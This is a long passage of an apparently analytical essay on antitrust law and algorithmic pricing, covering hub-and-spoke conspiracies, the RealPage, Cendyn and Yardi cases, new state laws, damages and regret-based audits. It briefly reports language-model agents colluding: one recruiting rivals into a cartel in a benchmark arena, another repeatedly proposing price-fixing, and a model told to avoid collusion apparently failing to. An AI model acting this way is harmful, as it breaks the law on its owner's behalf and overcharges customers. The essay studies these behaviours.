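A landlord who lets her software use competitors' private data may get better forecasts, but she takes on a legal risk. An agent that refuses to use the data removes much of that risk, and one that refuses to make deals with rivals removes a larger risk. Keeping prices high through rewards and punishments is usually legal, so an agent that refuses to do it removes almost no legal risk.

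### Deals between rivals

Courts call price-fixing agreements illegal per se, so a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. Two landlords who agree on a rent are liable even if one of them later breaks the agreement.

An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if they use software to carry it out. In 2015 the Justice Department charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing code to keep to them. He pleaded guilty.

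The law is less clear when the agents make the deal themselves, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it recruited its competitors into a cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. Suppose two landlords' agents exchange messages and settle on a rent of $1,900 without either landlord knowing. A plaintiff has to show a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", in the words of the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), and the landlords could say that they committed to nothing.

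They would probably lose that argument in a civil case. A company is liable for what its employees do on the job, even when they disobey instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction even though its purchasing agent had joined a boycott against orders. Software is not an employee, but nearly every American state has adopted a law under which two programs can form a binding contract without any person reviewing it. If software can commit its owner to a purchase, it would be odd if it couldn't also commit the owner to a price.

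Convicting the landlord herself of a crime would be harder, because prosecutors would have to show what she knew and intended. But she may not be able to claim ignorance for long, because the agents' messages leave a record, and an owner who reads it and leaves the agent running has arguably accepted the deal.

A proposal that the other side rejects is not an agreement, so it doesn't violate Section 1. But the FTC treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. Claude Fable 5 kept proposing price-fixing to GPT-5.5, which never accepted. In a real market, the FTC could still have brought a case against the proposing agent's owner.

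### When a supplier connects the competitors

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common third party, such as a software supplier. The supplier is the hub, and each competitor's contract with it is a spoke. Those contracts are usually legal. To prove that the whole arrangement is price-fixing, a plaintiff has to show an agreement among the competitors, called the rim.

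Competitors can form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, meaning an agreement among themselves, without speaking to each other. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, imagines a supplier that sells its software to a firm only if enough of the firm's competitors buy it too. Every firm that signs knows that the others are signing on the same condition, so the contract works as an invitation to collude. A fee that falls as more competitors join would be a subtler version.

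European courts can infer participation from even less evidence. Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, told travel agencies that it was capping the discounts they could offer. In 2016 the European Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message took part. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the cap or providing other evidence, such as proof that it regularly gave bigger discounts. Harrington argues that a firm which pays for pricing software is more culpable than those agencies, because nobody imposed the software on it, but his argument applies only if the firm knew that the software was designed to reduce competition.

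American plaintiffs rarely have a document that proves the competitors agreed with one another. They usually start with parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together, and then add what courts call plus factors. These include a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanging private data.

### One program, two hotel cases

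Two appeals courts have applied these rules to the same hotel software and reached opposite results. The software's main program, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least daily, and plaintiffs in both cases alleged that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Rainmaker developed the software, and Cendyn now owns it. Rainmaker also sold LRO, a program for landlords, until RealPage bought LRO.

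The first case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), was brought by people who had rented hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the western states, upheld the dismissal of their claim in an opinion by Judge Bea. The renters had originally alleged that the hotels agreed with one another (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy), but they abandoned that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for pricing software, taken together, had raised prices.

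Bea answered that Section 1 requires a link between the agreement and a restraint on competition. The licences left each hotel as free to compete as before, and no hotel had to follow the recommendations. The plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another's rooms. Bea added that an agreement among the hotels to follow the recommendations would "undoubtedly" violate Section 1.

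The Justice Department had supported the plaintiffs in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2024). The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The ruling stood, and the Supreme Court refused to take the case in April 2026 (*High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

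The second case concerns Atlantic City, New Jersey. A lower court had dismissed it for lack of a rim, but on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived it. The two courts disagreed on three points:

| Lower court's objection | Third Circuit's answer |
|---|---|
| The hotels adopted the software over fourteen years | The alleged conspiracy consists of how they used it from 2018, whenever they bought it |
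| The complaint did not show that the software pooled their data | It did allege this, and guests can't describe secret code before they get access to evidence |
| The hotels could override the recommended prices | Firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always keep to them |

The plaintiffs also allege that overriding a price was difficult. They claim that Cendyn wanted overrides only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. A Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

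High prices alone would not have been enough to infer collusion. The court acknowledged that a few large hotels may avoid price cuts simply because each expects the others to respond. But it thought casino-hotels had an unusually strong reason to fill rooms, because guests also gamble. In 2017, about 72% of the Atlantic City casino industry's revenue came from gambling and 11% from rooms. The court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for keeping rates high while rooms stood empty.

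The hotels' behavior could have explanations other than an agreement. The plaintiffs allege that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. That would raise room revenue by about 19%, which might make up for some lost gambling revenue. Consumer prices also rose by about 14% over those years. And Hard Rock, one of the defendants, showed no clear trend in its prices, while its occupancy mostly rose. But a court deciding whether to dismiss a case must accept the plaintiffs' factual claims and ask only whether they make an agreement plausible, though the plaintiffs will need much better evidence to win.

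The Third Circuit rejected the hotels' request to reconsider, as Santoni (2026) reported on 5 October in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might review. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in its advisory *Leaving Las Vegas* (Mondaq), attributes the difference to the facts alleged. The second reading seems better, because Bea never had to decide whether the hotels had agreed with one another, and only the Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged pooled data.

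Still, both complaints describe Cendyn's software. Unless Cendyn set it up differently in the two cities, the software pooled the hotels' data in both cities or in neither. If the evidence shows that it never pooled the data, the Atlantic City plaintiffs will lose much of what distinguishes their case.

### Automatic illegality or balancing

Courts disagree about what else a plaintiff has to prove once she has shown that landlords or hotels made an agreement. Under the per se rule, proof of the agreement is enough. Under the rule of reason, a court studies the market and weighs the harm to competition against any benefits.

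The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason could decide a case like RealPage's. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with pricing software cut their rents faster than other landlords during the 2008–2010 recession. RealPage could present that as a benefit to tenants under the rule of reason, but it would make no difference under the per se rule.

In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the tenants' class action against RealPage to proceed. He found an agreement plausible mainly because each landlord gave RealPage private data, knowing that its competitors did the same and that RealPage would use it all to recommend rents. But he applied the rule of reason instead of treating the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing, because the landlords had not handed over all control of their rents. Most of the landlords have since settled.

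A year later, Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington took the stricter view in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.*, a case against Yardi, another supplier of rent-setting software, and ten owners or operators of apartments. He ruled that collusion through an algorithm can be classic price-fixing, according to A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024). Foley & Lardner's *Federal Court Applies Antitrust Standard of Per Se Illegality to “Algorithmic Pricing” Case* contrasts this with earlier algorithmic-pricing cases, in which courts had applied the rule of reason at the motion-to-dismiss stage. *Algorithm Price-Fixing Ruling May Lower Antitrust Claims Bar* (Goodman, Naranjo and Holtz, 2025) describes an apparent split among the trial courts.

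The split comes partly from uncertainty about what the landlords agreed to do. If they agreed to charge what the software recommended, they fixed prices, and it shouldn't matter that a program calculated the figure. If they agreed only to pool their data and each then set its own rents, they exchanged information, which is not illegal per se. The Third Circuit treats such an exchange as evidence that can support an inference of price-fixing. RealPage's landlords fall in between, because they pooled data and usually charged the recommended rent or something close to it.

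In March 2026 the judge in the Seattle case dismissed ten out-of-state defendants because his court had no jurisdiction over them, as Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026) reports. Yardi remained the lead defendant. That month it was seeking to win without a trial, which the renters opposed, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*.

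Another case against Yardi shows that liability can depend heavily on which data the software uses. In July 2025, a California state court heard Yardi's request for judgment without a trial, according to the *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025). Yardi won that autumn, after the evidence indicated that its software did not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rents.

An agent that refuses private data would therefore give its owner a strong defence, though not a complete one, because competitors could also agree to follow recommendations based on public prices. A plaintiff would have to prove that agreement with other evidence.

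### A test for a hidden agreement

Economists have looked for signs of an agreement in prices. Harrington's test builds on his finding that a software supplier gains nothing from a general markup when each firm decides for itself whether to buy the software. If the firms have agreed to adopt it together, the supplier does best by managing them as a cartel. As more firms join, fewer are left to undercut them, so the supplier can set their prices higher.

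The example used earlier for Harrington and Ortner's model, where each unit costs $30, shows the difference. Harrington's formulas give these average prices:

| Share of firms using the software | Users, if each decided alone | Users, if they agreed | Non-users, if the users agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100 | $105 | $100 |
| 50% | $100 | $112 | $102 |
| 75% | $100 | $121 | $104 |
| 100% | $100 | $135 | |

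An investigator could compare cities, or the same city over time, to check whether users of the software charge more when more of their competitors have it. She would need to know which firms adopted it, what they charged, and what else might have affected their prices.

Harrington considers two other signs of an agreement less reliable. Non-users' prices should also rise as more firms adopt the software, but non-users may take a while to learn that they can charge more. Users should charge more than non-users, but if firms with low costs are more likely to buy the software, their lower prices could hide the markup.

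His preferred test can also give wrong results. The software raises prices more steeply when demand is strong, and this effect grows as more firms use it. In data from boom years alone, prices will therefore rise with adoption even without an agreement. The test can also miss a cartel that includes every firm in the market, even those without the software, because adding users may then not change the average price.

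Harrington presents the German petrol stations as a proof of concept, because margins there rose as stations adopted pricing software. But the evidence fits his model only loosely. Margins in three-station markets rose only when all three stations had the software, whereas the model predicts a smaller increase when two have it. He also notes that the test doesn't work in markets with two firms, because any agreement there has to include both.

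A more serious problem is that learning agents could produce the same pattern without an agreement. The Q-learning agents in the test market kept prices high only when paired with each other, so prices there would also rise as more firms adopted them. Harrington's test distinguishes a cartel from a supplier that maximises its fees, but not from software that has learned to collude by itself. He proposes the test as one plus factor among others, and it is not strong enough to be much more than that. A defendant in a hotel case retained Harrington after he had started the study.

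### What the new state laws add

Because an agreement is so hard to prove, some states have made it easier to win a case or have banned certain software outright.

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitors' data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence" a price or commercial term. Using or distributing one is illegal only if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already illegal, or if the user or distributor also coerces someone into adopting the algorithm's price.

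The ban on coercion doesn't require an agreement among competitors. It could apply to a supplier that threatens to cut off customers that depart from its prices, as in Harrington and Ortner's model. It might also apply to a pricing adviser who goes to a manager's supervisor every time the manager rejects a recommended rent. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide how much pressure qualifies.

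Under AB 325, a complaint brought under California's antitrust law also has to make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would help a complaint like the one from Atlantic City. It would help the Las Vegas claim much less, because those plaintiffs had stopped alleging an agreement among the hotels.

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them with an algorithm, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats knowing or reckless use of such software as an agreement, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another. It also doesn't distinguish private data from public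 data, so a New York landlord may need an agent that refuses to use shared software even when the software relies only on advertised rents.

| Conduct | Section 1 | California | New York, for rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on prices with a rival | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Using shared software with rivals' private data | Illegal if competitors agreed to restrain trade | The same, and coercion is illegal too | Illegal if knowing or reckless |
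| Using shared software with rivals' public prices | Illegal if competitors agreed to restrain trade | The same, and coercion is illegal too | Probably illegal if knowing or reckless |
| Matching a rival with a separate agent, without an agreement | Legal | Legal | Legal |

Other measures are narrower. In 2024, San Francisco became the first American city to ban rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, and Philadelphia soon followed. Connecticut's law also targets nonpublic data. In Congress, Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would let courts presume an agreement when competitors share such data through a pricing algorithm.

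RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are speech and that the state's law therefore violates the First Amendment. It had already made a similar argument against the city of Berkeley, California. New York can answer that price-fixing always involves speech, since competitors have to communicate somehow, and that the Constitution has never protected it. This answer is strongest when the software pools confidential leases and weaker when it only analyses public rents, because giving advice based on public information is ordinarily legal. Covering both kinds of software makes New York's law more difficult to defend in court, though it also makes the law harder to evade.

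### Why tacit collusion stays legal

None of these laws stops two firms from using separate agents that learn to match each other's high prices. The firms have made no agreement, and courts also have a practical reason not to intervene. In *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, agreed that such pricing is bad for customers but thought it close to impossible to write an order that would fix it. A court would have to tell a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors are likely to react. A manager who knows that the petrol station across the street will match her price cut can't put that out of her mind, and a judge couldn't check whether she had.

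This reason is much weaker for software. A court can order a supplier to remove an input or change a formula, and RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department already restricts the data its software may use. In the test market, an order could require an agent to charge the price that would earn it the most this period, given its rival's current price. An inspector could check compliance by running the program with different rival prices, which she can't do with a manager.

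The order would be harder to write for a real market, because it would have to allow for future vacancies and rely on an estimate of demand. Simply telling a language model to avoid collusion might not work, as the small DeepSeek model showed. An agent that keeps learning may also behave differently six months after the inspection.

Holding a firm liable for its agent's past prices may also be unfair. A firm can avoid making a deal, but it may not know that its agent has learned to punish price cuts, and it could not easily have noticed. An order that only changed the agent's future behaviour would avoid this problem, as would a rule that made firms liable only after a warning.

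Even with better remedies, Section 1 would still require an agreement, so a general ban on tacit collusion by software would probably need new legislation. The FTC has somewhat more room because it can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. But when it used that power in the 1980s against four makers of a petrol additive, an appeals court rejected the case. The companies had independently adopted practices that made it easier to keep prices high, such as announcing price increases early. The court held that the FTC needed evidence that the companies had anticompetitive intent or lacked a legitimate business reason for the practices.

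Few of the agents in the experiments would clearly fail that standard, since their owners only asked them to make a profit. A rule like RealPage's alleged hard floor comes closer to failing it, because a supplier would struggle to give a business reason for blocking profitable rent cuts.

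## Whether the penalties change what a firm would buy

How much antitrust law influences a landlord's choice of pricing agent depends on what she expects to lose by breaking the law. RealPage has settled with the Justice Department, and 41 landlords and property managers have settled with renters, so we can compare what they gave up with what coordination may have earned them.

### What RealPage has to change

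A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported. RealPage pays no fine and admits no wrongdoing. Its costs come from the changes it has to make, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) lists in detail. Many of them answer a particular allegation:

| Alleged practice | New rule |
|---|---|
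| The software used rivals' private data to set each night's rents | It may use only the landlord's own private data and public data |
| RealPage trained its models on current leases | Other landlords' data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| The hard floor blocked rents below the lowest peer's | Landlords must be able to let rents fall below the peer range as far as they can rise above it |
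| The governor limited cuts more than increases | The limits must be equal, and the landlord sets them |
| Revenue protection lowered the target number of leases | RealPage may only round the target to a whole number |
| Advisers pressed landlords to accept recommendations | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting, or its staff for persuading them |

The ban on private data has two exceptions. For a new building, RealPage can use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area until the new building has two years of its own data. RealPage can also make limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024.

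A monitor paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years and can read the software's code. The Justice Department can extend the monitor's term by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. If the department decides within five years that the terms haven't fixed the problem, it can ask the court for additional terms.

These terms could also help a supplier whose software never used private data. The Department of Justice had accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that rival suppliers could not compete with its pool of landlords' data unless they built a similar pool. Losing current private data removes part of that advantage, but RealPage can still train its models on old leases from millions of apartments, which a new supplier doesn't have.

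### What the landlords have paid

The renters' class action cost the landlords far more. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.925 million with the 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing. According to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, about $120 million goes to the renters' lawyers, and about $222 million will remain for renters before administrative costs. The split hardly matters for deterrence, because the landlords pay the same amount whoever receives it.

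The settlements with states and the District of Columbia are much smaller. Greystar, one of the largest American landlords, paid several states $7 million in 2025 and agreed not to set rents with RealPage (WSOC-TV, 2026). LivCor paid nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Washington, D.C. settled with two landlords for $1.4 million in June 2026 (Brown, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*, 2026) and with two more for $9.3 million in September (Monterose, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*, 2026). Together, these settlements total less than $25 million.

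The total may still grow. The renters are continuing their case against RealPage and several landlords, including Essex Property Trust and UDR. In October 2026 an Oregon judge refused to dismiss that state's lawsuit against RealPage, according to the state's announcement, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026). Several states are also appealing against the class settlements, which could stop them from seeking their own damages, and 25 others support them, according to *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims* (Perlman, 2026). Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has postponed Washington, D.C.'s trial, which was set for March 2027.

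White House economists estimated that coordination cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023, and the class settlement is about 9% of that. The settlement covers seven years of rent, however, so 9% overstates how much of the harm the landlords have repaid. But only some of the defendants have settled, and the amount reflects the chance that the renters would have lost at trial. The estimate also assumes that the landlords coordinated, which the renters would have had to prove.

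Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the overcharge at $25 a month per apartment. The settlement comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments that RealPage's software priced, or roughly three and a half months of that overcharge. The settlement covers 85 months, so if the overcharge stayed at $25 throughout, the landlords have so far paid about 4% of the total.

The plan for dividing the money among renters assumes larger overcharges, between 2% and 13% of rent depending on the city. On a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month, and the landlords would have paid an even smaller share of the overcharge. No court has tested those percentages, however, and the landlords may have paid without ever having coordinated.

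### How likely a penalty has to be

Coordination stops being worthwhile when the chance of having to pay a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain:

$$\theta P > G$$

The expected penalty exceeds the gain from coordinating when θ*P* > *G*, where θ is the chance that the firm has to pay the penalty, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. Under the treble damages rule, a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the proven harm, plus legal costs. If the harm to customers equals the firm's gain, *P* is 3*G* before legal costs, and θ has to be above one third for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

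In the test market, the threshold is a little lower because the firms lose some sales when they raise prices. At the monopoly price of $1.925, each firm's customers overpay by about 45 cents a unit on 36.49 units, or 16.5 per period, while the firm gains only 11.45. Treble damages come to about 49.5, so a 23% chance of paying them makes the monopoly price unprofitable. The firms could respond by coordinating on a lower price, so the chance has to reach about 30% to make any overcharge unprofitable.

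Published estimates of the chance that authorities catch a cartel look lower than this, but they usually cover a single year. Bryant and Eckard's *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991) estimates 13–17% a year for American cartels. Its sample includes only cartels that the authorities caught, so the true figure is probably lower.

A yearly chance adds up, because a cartel that escapes this year can still pay for this year's overcharge later. Suppose a firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents and has a chance *h* each year of having to pay treble damages on everything it has overcharged so far. For each dollar it overcharges now, it should expect to pay, in today's money,

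$$\frac{3 \times 0.9h}{1 - 0.9(1-h)}$$

At *h* = 15%, this is about $1.72, so coordinating loses money. The firm breaks even at a yearly chance of about 5.6%. Treble damages could therefore deter cartels even if the true chance were less than half Bryant and Eckard's estimate.

But this calculation assumes that a firm that is caught pays the full amount. If landlords can settle for 4% of the overcharge, coordination is profitable even when a lawsuit is certain, so raising the chance of detection cannot make it unprofitable.

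This probably understates what a landlord fears. She also pays her own lawyers, and a court can hold one member of a conspiracy liable for the whole group's damages. At $25 a month, treble damages for all of RealPage's users would be roughly $27 billion. Even a small chance of owing a large part of that could lead a cautious landlord to avoid the software. The same fear might lead landlords who think they did nothing wrong to settle.

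### Fines and damages have different effects on price

The kind of penalty matters as well as its size. Joseph Harrington's *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (2005) models a cartel that chooses how its price changes over time, knowing that the authorities may detect it. According to Garra's summary, fixed fines don't change the price that the cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it, and they lower it further when the damages multiple or the chance of detection is higher.

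We can see why in a simpler calculation. Suppose the two firms in the test market face the same chance of paying treble damages whatever price they charge. They then choose the joint price that earns the most after expected damages:

| Chance of paying | Most profitable joint price | Profit per firm after expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.925 | 33.75 |
| 10% | $1.874 | 28.9 |
| 20% | $1.774 | 24.7 |
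| 30% or more | $1.473 | 22.30 |

Each extra cent of overcharge adds to the damages, so the firms overcharge less. By contrast, an expected fine of 5 per period lowers each firm's profit by the same amount at every coordinated price, so $1.925 remains the most profitable of those prices. A fixed fine can still stop a cartel from forming if the firms expect it to cost more than the 11.45 they gain.

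The table also shows that moderate enforcement can have little effect on prices. With a 10% chance of paying treble damages, each firm loses nearly 5 per period in expected damages, but customers pay only 5 cents less.

### Simulated damages for language models

Garra's experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 suggests that damages can also lower the prices that language-model agents set. Each condition had seven runs of 300 periods. A simulated regulator deducted a penalty from each agent's profit. The agents saw only the remaining profit and didn't know the formula or that a regulator existed.

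The penalty was the agent's accumulated damages multiplied by the chance of detection. Each period, the regulator kept 90% of the agent's earlier damages and added 15% of the current overcharge. The chance of detection was zero for the first 24 periods. It then started at 2% and rose when the average price over the last 25 periods was more than a fifth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. It also rose temporarily whenever the agents raised their prices.

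Under this formula, two firms that stay at the monopoly price face a 66% chance of detection and a penalty of about 16.3 per period. Each keeps 17.4, less than the 22.30 it would earn by competing.

These are the results for Fish and colleagues' P1 prompt:

| Condition | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | $1.730 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.582 | 6 of 7 |
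| Simulated damages | $1.508 | 3 of 7 |

The evidence that damages work better than a warning is weak. If the two were equally effective, a difference at least as large as the one observed (six runs versus three) would occur by chance about one time in four.

The agents also lowered their prices more than the penalty justified. By the same formula, two firms could have held a price of about $1.65 and each kept roughly 26.9 after the penalty. The agents may have missed this price because the extra penalty for raising prices made it look worse than it was. A more capable agent might find it and coordinate just enough to stay profitable.

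Unlike a real court, the simulated regulator knew the competitive price and deducted damages every period. The RealPage settlements cover rent paid since October 2018, but the judge didn't approve them until eight years later. An agent that learns from monthly profit would never connect such a payment with the rents that caused it. An owner who wanted the agent to take damages into account would have to subtract an estimate of them from the profit it learns from.

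The regulator also penalised high prices whether or not anyone had agreed on them, so Garra's result suggests what might happen if the law penalised tacit collusion.

### From a court to a purchase

The person who chooses a landlord's pricing software may not be the one who worries about lawsuits. A revenue manager wants higher revenue this year, while the company would pay any damages much later, perhaps after she has left. A penalty can change the purchase only if someone considers those future damages when choosing the software.

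In November 2024 the Justice Department updated its guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's antitrust compliance programme. Their assessment can affect whether they charge the company and what penalty they seek. Prosecutors should now ask whether the company has assessed the risks of its pricing software, whether compliance staff helped introduce it, and how quickly the company could correct a bad decision by the software.

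This gives a compliance officer a reason to question the revenue manager's choice. She can ask the supplier which data the software uses and whether managers can freely reject its recommendations. She will find it much harder to tell whether the software keeps rents high because it predicts that rivals will match them. She is therefore more likely to reject software that shares data than software that has learned to coordinate without sharing data.

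Contracts can also move the risk from the buyer to the supplier. In a warranty, the supplier promises something about the product, for example that it doesn't use other landlords' private data. In an indemnity, the supplier promises to cover the landlord's losses if someone sues her over the software.

An indemnity could favour a conscientious agent, because a supplier that knows its software doesn't coordinate can offer one more cheaply. Suppose a supplier makes $5 a month on each apartment after its costs, and its software adds $25 to the rent by coordinating. Treble damages would be $75 a month. A supplier that promises to cover them loses money on average if the chance of paying is above one in fifteen. A supplier whose agent refuses to coordinate could make the same promise and expect to pay mainly for defending groundless lawsuits.

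An indemnity protects the landlord only if the supplier can pay. A small supplier might promise to cover everything, then go bankrupt after the first large judgment and leave the landlord to pay the rest. Courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to cover deliberate price-fixing. If a wealthy supplier does cover the landlord's losses, the landlord has less reason to care whether the supplier's software coordinates.

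RealPage's settlement required the company to notify its customers that it may not seek competitors' private data for use in setting rents. A landlord who has read that notice would find it hard to claim later that she saw nothing wrong with another supplier's software that uses such data.

### Safer data without lower rents

The penalties so far give landlords a strong reason to avoid rivals' private data. The federal settlement restricts its use, and avoiding it helped Yardi win its California case. Yardi still faces the renters' lawsuit in Seattle, and *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit* (Beck, 2026) reported on 1 December that they had added more landlords as defendants. But a landlord following these cases would probably conclude that she should change the data her software uses before she worries about its prices.

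She could do that without buying an agent that refuses to coordinate. Suppose she has three options in a market where her rival's agent coordinates too and retaliates permanently against price cuts:

| Agent | Profit per period | Legal risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates using rivals' private data | 33.75, plus any gain from better forecasts | Substantial |
| Coordinates using only public prices, without an agreement | 33.75 | Very low |
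| Refuses to coordinate | 22.30 once the rival responds | Very low |

The landlord would give up private data if the expected penalty exceeded what better forecasts are worth to her. She would choose the agent that refuses to coordinate over the one that uses public prices only if the expected penalty for using public prices exceeded 11.45. The law sets no penalty for coordinating through public prices, so multiplying damages by three or even ten would not change her choice.

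Losing private data may still make coordination harder. A landlord who offers a new tenant one free month on a year's lease cuts the rent by about 8% without changing the advertised figure. Rivals' software could respond to this discount if it had data from the actual leases. With only advertised rents, it may miss the discount, which makes high rents harder to sustain.

How much the ban on private data helps depends on what counts as public. Under RealPage's settlement, public data includes any rent or discount that a landlord offers to someone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. That seems to let a competitor send someone posing as a renter and enter what he learns. Renewal offers are harder to observe this way because landlords make them privately to existing tenants. Tenants renewing their leases may therefore gain the most from the ban, even if their landlord never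 buys an agent that refuses to coordinate.

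## How a buyer or regulator could tell which agents refuse

A landlord who wanted an agent that refuses to coordinate would have trouble recognising one, and a court would have trouble giving her credit for using it, because prices alone don't show whether an agent is coordinating. In the test market, $1.925 is the monopoly price if each unit costs $1 to make, but the competitive price if each unit costs about $1.53. An agent with a poor estimate of demand could also charge $1.925, whatever its rival did.

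### Regret in a price record

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing a seller's record for regret. Regret is the extra profit the seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one, if rivals' prices had stayed as they were. An agent that stays at $1.925 for fear of retaliation has high regret, because the calculation leaves retaliation out. As a formula, average regret over *T* periods is

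$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in period *t*, *c* is the cost per unit, and $x_t(p)$ is how much the seller would have sold at price *p* in that period. The rule σ replaces prices, for example changing every price of $1.925 to $1.66, and the formula uses the most profitable rule.

Suppose a firm in the test market mostly charges $1.925 and occasionally tries two lower prices at random, while its rival always charges $1.925. The last three columns show the first firm's profit per period under different assumptions about its cost.

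| Price | Share of periods | Units sold | Cost $1 | Cost $1.30 | Cost $1.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.925 | 90% | 36.5 | 33.75 | 22.8 | 14.4 |
| $1.80 | 5% | 48.6 | 38.9 | 24.3 | 13.1 |
| $1.66 | 5% | 62.4 | 41.2 | 22.5 | 8.1 |
| **Regret** | | | **6.8** | **1.5** | **0.4** |

If the cost is $1, the firm would have earned about 7.4 more in 90% of periods and 2.3 more in another 5% by charging $1.66, an average gain of 6.8 per period. If the cost is $1.53, the firm's best price was $1.925, and its small regret comes only from its experiments.

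A weaker measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline, Long and Zhang show why this isn't enough. In their example, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay more than 50 cents. It charges them 30 cents and charges everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, but it would have earned more by charging everyone else 60 cents instead of 66 while still charging the first group 30. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found that the weaker measure can miss high prices even when no seller has private information.

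### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs the seller's prices, its sales, and the probability that the agent would choose each price in each period, but not the agent's source code. The probabilities let her estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the agent charged $1.66 in a random 5% of periods, she multiplies the sales in those periods by 20 and counts the other periods as zero. On average, this gives the sales the agent would have made by charging $1.66 every time.

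She also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost. Within that range, she uses the cost that makes the seller's regret lowest.

The original test required the agent to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every period. Hartline, Wang and Zhang dropped this requirement, but their auditor assumes the worst case for the agent, which is that at any price it never tried, it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did try. If a refusing agent always charges $1.473 and sells 47.14 units, the auditor would assume it could have sold as many at $1.55 and earned 25.9 instead of 22.30, so a competitive agent that never experiments could fail the test.

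The test also needs a lot of data. Suppose an agent in the test market chooses among ten prices up to $2 and charges each at least 5% of the time. The auditor wants to be 95% sure of passing the agent if its regret is below 0.5 per period and failing it if its regret is above 1. The formula in both papers gives a figure of over 100 billion periods as sufficient. That figure covers the worst case, in which demand can change in any way from one period to the next. Hartline, Wang and Zhang got informative estimates from a million simulated rounds, but without the 95% guarantee. They consider the method best suited to online markets with frequent sales. A landlord who signs a few hundred leases a year couldn't supply enough data.

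### High prices that could still pass

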